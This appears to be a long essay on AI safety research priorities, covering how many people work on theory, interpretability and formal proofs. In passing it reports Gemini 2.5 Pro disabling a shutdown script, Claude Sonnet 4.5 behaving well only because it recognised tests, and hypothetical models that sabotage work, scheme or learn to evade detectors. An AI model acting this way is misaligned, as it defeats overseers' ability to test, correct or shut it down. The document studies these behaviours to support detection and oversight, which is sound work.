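A company could also prepare by making AIs better at conceptual reasoning before making them more capable in general. It could then hand off the research to a weaker AI, which would be less able to scheme. Critics worry that an AI that reasons better about concepts would also reason better about its own goals, and might discover that those goals differ from what people want. The roadmap recommends this kind of training only with care, partly because it could speed up AI development.

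These preparations are a reason to fund some conceptual research now, but not all of it. If a theory is ten years from completion and trustworthy AIs could finish it in months, three more years of human progress on it may save very little time. The work that has to exist before the handoff is worth much more. It includes clear statements of problems and records of ideas that looked right but weren't, because a formula with a well-hidden flaw is a good test of an AI reviewer. AIs will probably have read the published examples already, so researchers might have to keep some new results private, which would slow down colleagues who could have built on them.

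Redwood Research doesn't go this far. Greenblatt's long list of ways to improve alignment includes agent foundations, but only with a question mark and a remark that understanding it better might help. A low-budget planner could reasonably conclude that the field needs a few people to build tests but no additional theorists.

But the people who build the tests also have to recognise a good answer. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could judge the agents' papers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. Few people have worked that long on what a goal is or what would make an AI accept correction. If funders let that group shrink because they expect AIs to take over the research soon, a company preparing for a handoff may find that hardly anyone can tell whether its AIs are ready. It couldn't train replacements during a pause of a few months.

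## Whether the slow work is in fact neglected

Companies that hope to leave theory to AI systems will need people who can judge the results, and there may already be very few of them. The most detailed estimates of how many people work in the field come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas. For most of them, it estimates how many people work on the agenda full-time and lists some of their papers and online posts.

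| Kind of work | Agenda | Full-time staff | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual research | Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Conceptual research | Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents | 3 | 6 |
| Conceptual research | Predicting when powerful agents would seek power or resist correction | 1–10 | 10 |
| Conceptual research | Keeping an AI's goals stable when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 4 |
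| Formal guarantees | Proving that an AI's output meets a specification | 10–100 | 5 |
| Formal guarantees | Proving that a safety process would work with enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Reverse engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Low-budget work | Training models to give better outputs | over 500 | at least 18 |
| Low-budget work | Making training data with AI | 50–150 | 8 |
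| Low-budget work | Adding filters and monitors to a finished model | at least 100 | 6 |
| Low-budget work | Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Low-budget work | Control | 5–50 | 22 |

The four theory agendas in the table have between 6 and 33 people in total, or fewer if people listed twice, such as Wentworth, are counted once. Arb Research names another eight people under agent foundations, two of whom also work on agendas in the table. At least fifteen times as many people work on training models to give better outputs as on the four theory agendas combined.

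The other slow work is less obviously neglected. More people may work on formal guarantees than on control, the approach Shlegeris and his colleagues favour. About as many people work on reverse engineering as on any low-budget agenda except training. But most of these researchers probably don't want a complete explanation of a network. According to the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), most researchers who take networks apart piece by piece only want to understand them well enough to reveal problems such as deception.

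### How reliable the counts are

Arb Research calls its review shallow because its staff are not specialists in most of these topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. They used public information, collected more than 3,000 links with the help of a language model, and kept about 800. They asked ten friends to read the draft and fifty safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. The review still listed three of AE Studio's papers under invented titles, which Arb corrected after a commenter from the company pointed them out.

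The method could undercount theorists. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people already know how to write papers about. A theorist who spends a year failing to define a goal may publish nothing. But the method could also favor theorists, because the reviewers went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists publish, while companies keep some of their research private. This may be why the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of people, with only six papers from at least 100 people working on filters and monitors, and ten from ten or fewer people working on natural abstractions.

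The gap between theory and training is too large for counting errors alone to explain. Even if there were three times as many theorists as the highest estimate and only a third as many people training models as estimated, there would be about 100 theorists and 170 people training models. But counting errors could easily erase or reverse the gap between formal guarantees and control.

The headcounts are rough. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that more than 1,000 people were working on training models to give better outputs, twice the minimum estimate in the 2025 edition. Half of them probably didn't leave in a year, since Arb Research thinks the field is growing by about 20% annually. The reviewers probably changed whom they counted.

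Other estimates rose between the two editions. The estimate for attacking models to find their faults went from 10–50 people to at least 100, and the estimate for sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate concepts, went from 10–50 to 50–100. Some of this growth came from a more thorough search, because the 2024 edition had only about 300 links. The estimate for evaluations had risen earlier, from roughly 63 people in the 2023 edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, to at least 100 a year later.

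### What companies choose to study

Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at Anthropic, less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% at Meta, and less than 1% at xAI. These figures are hard to compare because companies organise the work differently. Meta, for example, mixes safety into its research on making models more capable.

Even if only 5% of a 2,000-person company worked on safety, that would be 100 people, ten times the team Shlegeris imagines. But few safety staff seem to do slow theoretical work. Arb lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including one for interpretability, but none named for conceptual research or formal guarantees.

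The companies' older publications show a similar pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts each paper into one category based on its title and abstract. About 39% of the papers were on better ways to use human feedback, and 24% were on interpretability. Only two papers, or 3%, were on safety by design, which includes formal proofs. Conceptual research did not have its own category, but three papers were on whether AI systems seek power.

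Some quick research was just as rare. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control and only one on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. By late 2025, Arb Research listed 22 papers and posts on control and 17 on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing starts to misbehave in many other ways. Arb's counts include work from outside the companies, so they aren't directly comparable with Delaney's, but both topics clearly grew. A topic can be neglected simply because it is new. If the experiments are cheap, people can catch up within a year or two, which is much harder with theory.

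Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might benefit companies by improving their reputation, helping them comply with regulations, or making their products more useful. They expected model organisms, safety by design, and research on how AI systems interact to progress slowly without outside support. This still looks right for safety by design. For work on proving that an AI's output meets a specification, Arb Research names funders including ARIA, a British government research agency, and several charitable funders, but no AI company.

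### Where outside money adds most

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that governments and charities add least when they pay for alignment research that also makes AI products more useful. Companies already have a strong reason to do that research, so a grant might replace the company's own money. Companies have less reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Their competitors may spend the same money on getting ahead, and it is easier to measure whether a product has improved than whether a rare disaster has become less likely. Companies may also keep most of the profits from AI while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

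Suppose a charity can pay for 20 researchers. If they work on human feedback, and companies would have hired 18 people to do the same work anyway, the charity has added only two. If they work on theory, and nobody else would have paid for that work, the charity has added all 20. Theory is then the better choice as long as each theorist is worth more than a tenth as much as each feedback researcher.

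This is a good argument against funding what companies already want, but a weaker one for funding slow research. Theoretical work that never helps anyone has no value, however few people do it. Guest and colleagues suggest neglected topics including honest AI, detecting unusual behaviour, and model organisms, all of which low-budget planners could support. The paper's reviewers sometimes disagreed with these examples. Guest and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask outside experts about each project, and to consider how it might increase risk as well as reduce it.

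The large number of people who train models is also weak evidence about low-budget safety planning, because most of them would probably have the same jobs if nobody had ever worried about misalignment. It is fairer to compare slow research with the quick research that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as control. Theory still looks small in that comparison, but the difference is no longer enormous.

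### What funders support now

Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the main sources of money outside the AI companies. Its call for technical safety proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million each if split evenly. Its other grants include more than $1 million for research on emergent misalignment, and it has supported interpretability, formal guarantees and Kosoy's theory.

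The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds alignment research through its Alignment Project. It has also supported Kosoy. Its own theorists are trying to prove that a safety process, such as having two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, would work if it had enough good data and training. Arb estimates that 5–10 people work on such proofs. The institute's theorists chose this goal partly because formally verifying a whole AI system may be too hard.

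The funders' names don't show how much they spend on theory, and Arb Research didn't add up public funding in 2025. The 2024 edition listed amounts for some projects in 2023 and 2024, including $737,000 for work on what makes an explanation of a network correct and $700,050 for a group studying how structures form in networks during training. For evaluations, it gave only a guess of "tens of millions". These figures suggest that small, slow projects can get money, but much less than evaluations do.

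Efforts to delay AI may be even more underfunded. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects, and he thinks technical research is considerably better funded than AI policy. The summary of his report cites quick estimates that work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much money as technical and policy research. He also mentions a count based on LinkedIn profiles that found three times as many researchers as advocates in AI governance. Dickens didn't seriously try to measure total spending, and he favours a moratorium, so his estimates are best treated as rough impressions.

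He doesn't think slow work in general is neglected, though. According to the summary, much of today's safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and funders should give more to quick, non-technical projects. If so, funders may neglect delay because it involves politics and advocacy rather than because it takes a long time.

### Why so few people do theory

Funders might have decided against conceptual research, too few people might be able to do it, or the people who tried it might have concluded that it doesn't work. More grants would fix the first problem, years of training might fix the second, and neither would help with the third.

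If funders were the main obstacle, one would expect good theorists to be looking for money and not finding it. Kosoy's agenda doesn't quite fit this. It has only three full-time researchers, but Arb Research lists four funders for it: ARIA, Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grants may have been small, and one agenda can't represent the whole field. Rejected proposals would be better evidence. If Coefficient Giving published how many strong proposals it had turned down in each of its 21 research areas, outsiders could see whether theorists did worse than other applicants.

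If theory were short of people, funders would struggle to spend the money they had set aside for it, and new training programmes would increase the number of theorists. Interpretability has an advantage in attracting researchers. Delaney and colleagues point out that it suits universities, because researchers don't need the largest models and can publish papers along the way. A theory student who spends four years on an unfinished definition may have nothing to show an employer. Dovetail, a small group working on agent foundations, has run a fellowship and published a report on it. If most of its fellows were still doing useful theory in five years, that would suggest that a lack of training had been part of the problem.

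There is also some evidence that people tried the work and gave up on it, as MIRI did when it closed its agent foundations team. Other theorists have criticised particular approaches in posts such as David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* and Max Harms's *Serious Flaws in CAST*, both of which Arb lists, but healthy theoretical fields also produce such criticism. Soares and colleagues, for example, disproved their own shutdown formula. It would be more worrying if theorists with very different approaches kept running into the same obstacle and left.

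Researchers also don't always abandon an approach when experts lose faith in it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse coding a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results. Arb still found 50–100 people working on it that year and listed 44 papers and posts, more than for any other interpretability agenda. If a field can stay that busy after a discouraging verdict, the small number of theorists is weak evidence that theory has failed.

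A funder could learn more by advertising several well-paid, five-year jobs in conceptual research. Many strong applications would suggest that money had been the obstacle. A small number of applications would be harder to interpret, because qualified people might not exist or might not believe in the work. The funder would have to ask experienced theorists why they didn't apply, including those who had left the field. A delay in AI development might bring them back if they mostly said that AI would arrive too soon, but probably not if they said that the problems were badly posed.

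A shortage of people and doubts among experts seem to explain the low numbers better than a general refusal to fund theory, but the evidence is thin. These causes can reinforce one another. If funders drop theory for several years, students will choose other subjects and experienced researchers will find other jobs. The few who remain will publish little, and the next funder may conclude from this that the work was never promising.

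## Whether neural networks can be fully understood, and what partial understanding is worth

Some researchers have also given up on ambitious interpretability. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete explanations of neural networks and now wanted to solve more immediate safety problems. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, soon argued that the field should keep trying. Nanda and Gao disagree about how likely the effort is to succeed and how useful a partial explanation would be.

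### What a complete explanation would add

Anyone with a network's weights can repeat every calculation it makes, but those billions of multiplications don't explain why it gives the answers it does. A complete explanation would describe what the network represents and how it uses this information, and would account for all its behaviour. It might also help researchers prove things about the network.

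A probe is a much simpler tool. Researchers might show a model thousands of true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a small detector to tell the two apart. If the detector later flags a falsehood when the model claims to have finished a job, they have good reason to check the job. If it doesn't, they have learned less, because the model may represent a planned deception differently from an ordinary false statement.

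To rule out a hidden goal, researchers need to know that they haven't missed anything important, which is hard to establish through ordinary testing. Suppose a model would sabotage its work in one conversation out of a million. If its developer tests 10,000 conversations, there is a 99% chance that none of them will contain sabotage. If customers then have a billion conversations with the model, it will sabotage its work in about 1,000 of them. With a complete explanation of how the model works, researchers could look for the cause of the sabotage in the weights without waiting for it to happen.

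### Why DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of how much people can do without a complete explanation. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Although Anthropic's researchers understood very little about what was happening inside the model, they used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity linked to being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

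A more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, did no better in this case. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. Ideally, each item stands for one recognisable concept. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, hoping for a way to translate any activity into readable concepts. They mostly measured how well the model still performed when they replaced its activity with the rebuilt version. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for the tool to be useful.

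The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from a few dictionary items would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a signal for whether the model can recall any facts about a person or place. The team made autoencoders a lower priority because these benefits didn't seem to justify the field's investment in them.

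This is evidence against one method, not against interpretability in general. But it makes complete explanations look less likely, because the autoencoders' errors show no sign of disappearing. The parts of a model's activity that an autoencoder can't rebuild could contain something important. Google DeepMind describes other obstacles. Networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, and when researchers disable one component, others may compensate, making it hard to tell what the disabled one did. Modern models also reason at length and use tools, so researchers have to explain many steps together.

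The team now wants researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are problems they can test on today's models that resemble something they will need to do later. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a secret goal, and other researchers try to find it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. The researchers found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning, without having to look inside the network. The model was confused about which instruction took priority, and when they clarified that shutdown came first, it always complied.

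Nanda's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. They would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think researchers with no clear milestones can easily fool themselves. They want more researchers to choose pragmatic work, but they don't want ambitious work to stop. Nanda himself sounds more pessimistic in an 80,000 Hours interview, where Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

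*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if every project has to beat simpler methods at a task, researchers will keep the projects that score well rather than those that produce understanding. This is most worrying for problems without a good proxy task. For example, a lie detector could pass a test by catching models that explicitly think about lying, yet miss strategic deception. DeepMind's team recognises this danger and suggests waiting for more capable models when today's are poor proxies. But waiting could be a mistake if the first good example of successful scheming is also the first dangerous one.

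### The case for going on

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he calls his personal opinion, Gao gives two reasons to keep trying to understand networks fully. First, understanding a network's mechanism can help researchers choose between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He compares this to fixing a program with a proper debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. Second, future AI will probably look very different from today's models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. In the Claude case, for example, they would like to know whether subtracting the same kind of pattern will work on the next model.

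Gao also thinks ambitious work has good feedback. Researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the network still performs as well. They can also test whether a circuit, the part of a network that performs a particular task, is necessary and sufficient for that task. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, although it also discourages researchers from using stricter tests, because their results would look worse. A sceptic could equally take the zeros as a sign that complete explanations are very far away.

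One commenter thought a neural network could not be fully understood, because no human can hold all the detail of an advanced AI in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question, the commenter said, would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. If Gao would accept a fairly reliable answer instead, the commenter wondered why he called the work ambitious. Another commenter replied that partial methods can achieve less. If developers train a model until a detector stops going off, they may teach it to evade the detector, whereas if they understood the cause, they might be able to fix it directly. This commenter would call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Most low-budget planners would not wait nearly that long.

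### Networks built to be understood

Another option is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made its function easier to trace.

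They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activity and kept the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits, but performance fell sharply when they froze the circuits instead.

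Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Safety researchers would like to predict more dangerous failures in this way before seeing them.

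The tasks were simple, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked easy. Each still took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of equally capable ordinary models. No company would accept such an alignment tax on its main product, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They also haven't found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

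The cost matters less if researchers use sparse models only to study ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for mechanisms that recur in larger networks. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest using bridges to study narrow subjects such as deception, which would cost less than explaining the whole model.

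Researchers have made some progress since then. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But researchers could explain each weight and still not know what billions of them do together.

### A network with ten parameters

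The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, thinks the field has spent too little time fully explaining slightly complex networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks for this purpose, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, without success.

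One of the smallest has ten parameters and two neurons. It reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and has to pick the second-largest, which in this case is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to a perfect version that people can follow by hand. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons behave like this:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| After reading 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After reading 5 | max(0, 5 − 3) = 2 | max(0, 3 − 5) = 0 |

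The network scores the first number as A − B, which is 2, and the second as B − A, which is −2. It picks the first number, 3, because its score is higher. If the first number had been larger than the second, B would have been positive instead of A, and the network would have picked the second.

The trained network's answer depends on whether *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ is positive or negative, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the inputs. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ were always equal, the network would never make a mistake. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ in a way that can't cause a mistake. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network gets the answer wrong only when *x*₀ and *x*₁ are almost the same.

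If every pair of inputs is a point on a plane, these mistakes fill two very thin wedges next to the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. Together, the wedges cover an angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π in the full circle. ARC tests the network on random inputs that are equally likely to fall in any direction, so the error rate should be:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

ARC estimated the network's error rate from its weights with a handful of calculations, and the estimate was almost the same as the measured rate. Getting an equally accurate estimate by testing would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

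ARC judges an explanation of a neural network by whether it yields a useful "mechanistic estimate", which is a prediction of the network's performance based on its structure. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. To be useful, a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing power.

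ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, which counts how many surprising facts an explanation relies on. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because the answer could have been either. The explanation of the ten-parameter network uses 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons of *a*₀ and *a*₁, and 22 for the two near-equalities. That is plausibly about as much as training had to get right to produce the network. In a deeper network, checking every region would take far too many bits, so researchers would have to find a simpler pattern.

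The 432-parameter network picks the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number, and others compute the largest number with a different number left out. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate so neatly, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as it adds neurons. ARC couldn't use what it knew to produce an estimate as good as one from sampling, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

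A model's size is an imperfect guide to how hard it is to explain, so the gap between 432 parameters and the billions in a language model doesn't show that complete explanations are hopeless. Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model larger, while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, made it both more capable and easier to interpret. ARC's standard is also demanding, since a person can understand a good deal about a machine without being able to calculate how often it fails. But someone who wants to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster does need that number. Language models can also easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so if researchers can't explain how 432 parameters do one of them, they are a long way from explaining everything a language model does.

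### Estimating rare failures

ARC has since had more success with larger, untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method starts with the range of likely inputs and calculates how each layer in turn transforms it. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer because ARC hadn't optimised the software.

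The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With about as much computing power as it takes to draw 10,000 samples, the method could sometimes estimate the chance of a one-in-a-million output to within 30%. The samples themselves would probably not include such an output. If the method worked on a trained language model, a developer could estimate how often the model would sabotage its work and then train it to lower that estimate.

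But a network with random weights can't have learned to hide a goal. Training creates structure that the current method doesn't track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, but deeper ones are much harder. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC admits that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. He writes that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". He also thinks ARC would have to monitor a network throughout training, because the workings of a finished network could in principle be hidden too well for anyone to recover. The method might then not help with models that are already trained.

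ARC's method would use software to analyse networks that people might never understand, and ARC isn't sure the approach should count as interpretability. Relying on software partly answers the objection that an advanced AI has too much detail for any human to hold in mind. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous may need a reliable calculation more than an explanation.

### Reading unspoken thoughts

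Researchers at Anthropic have looked for a part of the model that might be especially worth reading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a theory that people can report and reason about a small part of what their brains do, while the rest happens automatically.

*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains the Jacobian lens, the tool behind this work. The lens measures how each pattern of internal activity affects what a model eventually says, on average across many contexts. This reveals which concepts the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model can use these concepts flexibly for deliberate reasoning, while most of its other processing is unavailable for it.

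If they are right, researchers might learn a lot from a small part of a network. A complicated plan to deceive people would probably take deliberate reasoning, so its concepts might show up in this workspace even if the model never wrote them down. But the lens might completely miss a harmful habit that runs automatically, such as writing slightly worse code for safety projects. Finding nothing suspicious in the workspace would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than finding something suspicious would be of danger.

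### How much a partial explanation is worth

Partial interpretability has already been useful, but mostly for finding problems rather than ruling them out:

| What researchers have done | What they still can't do |
|---|---|
| Exposed misbehaviour that a model was hiding during tests | Show that a model isn't hiding anything else |
| Found a secret goal that other researchers had trained into a model | Show that a model has no secret goal |
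| Removed unwanted concepts during training so that a model didn't learn to misbehave more widely | List everything a model has learned |
| Predicted a failure from a circuit in a small model | Predict all the failures of a large one |
| Estimated the chance of rare outputs in random networks | Do the same for a trained frontier model |

An unfinished explanation can still be reassuring, because even a detector that misses some schemers can make a developer safer. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and a detector catches 60% of schemers with no false alarms. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the chance of scheming falls to about 9%. With a detector that catches 99% of schemers, it falls to about 0.25%.

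It is hard to know how many schemers the detector catches. Researchers can measure this on models they have trained to misbehave, but a model that learned to scheme by itself might work differently. If the detector catches only 10% of such models, a negative result lowers the chance that the model is scheming from 20% to only about 18%. The developer would see the same negative result whatever the detector's catch rate. Knowing why the detector works would help the developer estimate that rate, even if much of the network was still not understood.

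A partial explanation of a network therefore becomes gradually more useful for finding faults as it covers more. Its value for ruling out a hidden goal grows much more slowly, because a well-hidden goal would be in the part still unexplained. It is also more useful if it covers the parts of a model involved in planning and deception than if it covers the parts that handle quotation marks. A planner with little time has good reason to start with probes and steering, but can't expect improvements in them to prove that a model is safe.

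### The 2027 target

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic than DeepMind's team. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called for a major push on the field, with the aim of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Researchers would need to know roughly how often their methods fail to meet that aim, but they wouldn't need a complete explanation of every network.

By October 2026, developers could use interpretability to find some serious problems, including ones that a model concealed during tests. They had better tools for reading a model's unspoken concepts than in 2025, but still had no good way to measure how many well-hidden problems they were missing. Anthropic could partly measure this by having one team train secret goals into many models and another team look for them, then publishing the share found. A high share would be good evidence that the second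 team could find planted goals, but weaker evidence that it could find a goal that a model had developed by itself and learned to hide.

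## Whether formal guarantees can reach real AI systems

Tests and partial explanations can reveal that an AI is dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe. A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test, if someone has described the cases correctly. Researchers have proved useful properties of small networks and ordinary software, but they disagree about whether anyone can do the same for an AI that acts in the open world.

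### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability. In principle, nobody needs to understand how the AI works or how its developer trained it.

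Suppose a small neural network controls the pump that drains a reservoir, which overflows if the water rises above 10 metres. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of an overflow in 1,000 hours. In the world model, rain adds at most 2 metres an hour, and the pump has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. The water starts no higher than 8 metres. The numbers are invented.

Every hour, the network reads the water level, *x*, and decides how many metres to remove, *d*(*x*). If the pump works, the water will be no higher than 8 metres at the end of the hour as long as:

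*x* + 2 − *d*(*x*) ≤ 8, which means *d*(*x*) ≥ *x* − 6

The verifier has to prove this for every level from 0 to 8 metres. It could divide that range into short intervals and calculate the least water the network might remove in each one. If the inequality always holds, water that starts an hour at or below 8 metres will also end it at or below 8 metres, and the same is true of the next hour. Then only a pump failure can cause an overflow, and the chance of a failure in 1,000 hours is at most 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%.

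Testing the network at 10,000 different levels might have missed a narrow range in which it switches the pump off. The proof rules out any such range, but it still depends on the rainfall limit, the failure rate and the sensor's accuracy, all of which somebody had to estimate or assume.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain how to allow for such mistakes. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, its probability of being right for all *n* steps is at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error each hour, the model has about a 90.5% chance of being right for all 1,000 hours. The chance of an overflow could then be as high as 10.5%, with 1 point from the pump and 9.5 from errors in the model, which a better verifier wouldn't reduce.

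Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked are higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics are higher still. People are too complicated for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand, so the world model can allow a wide range of human behaviour and require the AI to be safe whatever people do within that range. This makes the model easier to trust but the specification harder to meet. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might not be able to drive at all.

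### A proof about a small transformer

The reservoir network has a single input, so a verifier can easily cover every case. For larger networks, the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 parameters, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the next one down, then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

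The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy was at least a certain figure. The simplest way to prove this is to run the model on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy. But this takes so much computation that the longest inputs they could manage were four numbers long, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. With 20 numbers, there would be more than 10³⁶.

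A much shorter proof relies on a fact about this kind of model. If the model is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more complicated mixtures of them. To cover the input 7, 50, 31, 12, for example, the researchers check inputs that contain 50, end in 12 and use no more than one other number. For even shorter proofs, they approximate parts of the model and assume the worst about whatever they have left out. They tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

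| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for impossible combinations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computing than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third saves much less computing and lowers the proven accuracy far more. The correction matters because a short proof may combine the worst case for one part of the model with the worst case for another, even if the two can't happen together. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of similar length, they could prove a higher accuracy when their explanation matched the model more closely.

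Trained networks contain many small irregularities that look like noise. These usually don't add up to much in practice, but researchers who don't know why have to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the proof useless. The problem would probably be worse in deep networks. If the allowance doubled at each of 50 layers, it would grow by a factor of about a million billion.

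Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why the noise stays small, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded the project, works on such estimates, including for the tiny networks in AlgZoo.

Later work has used the method largely to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can turn an explanation of a network into a proof, then measure the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. It cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

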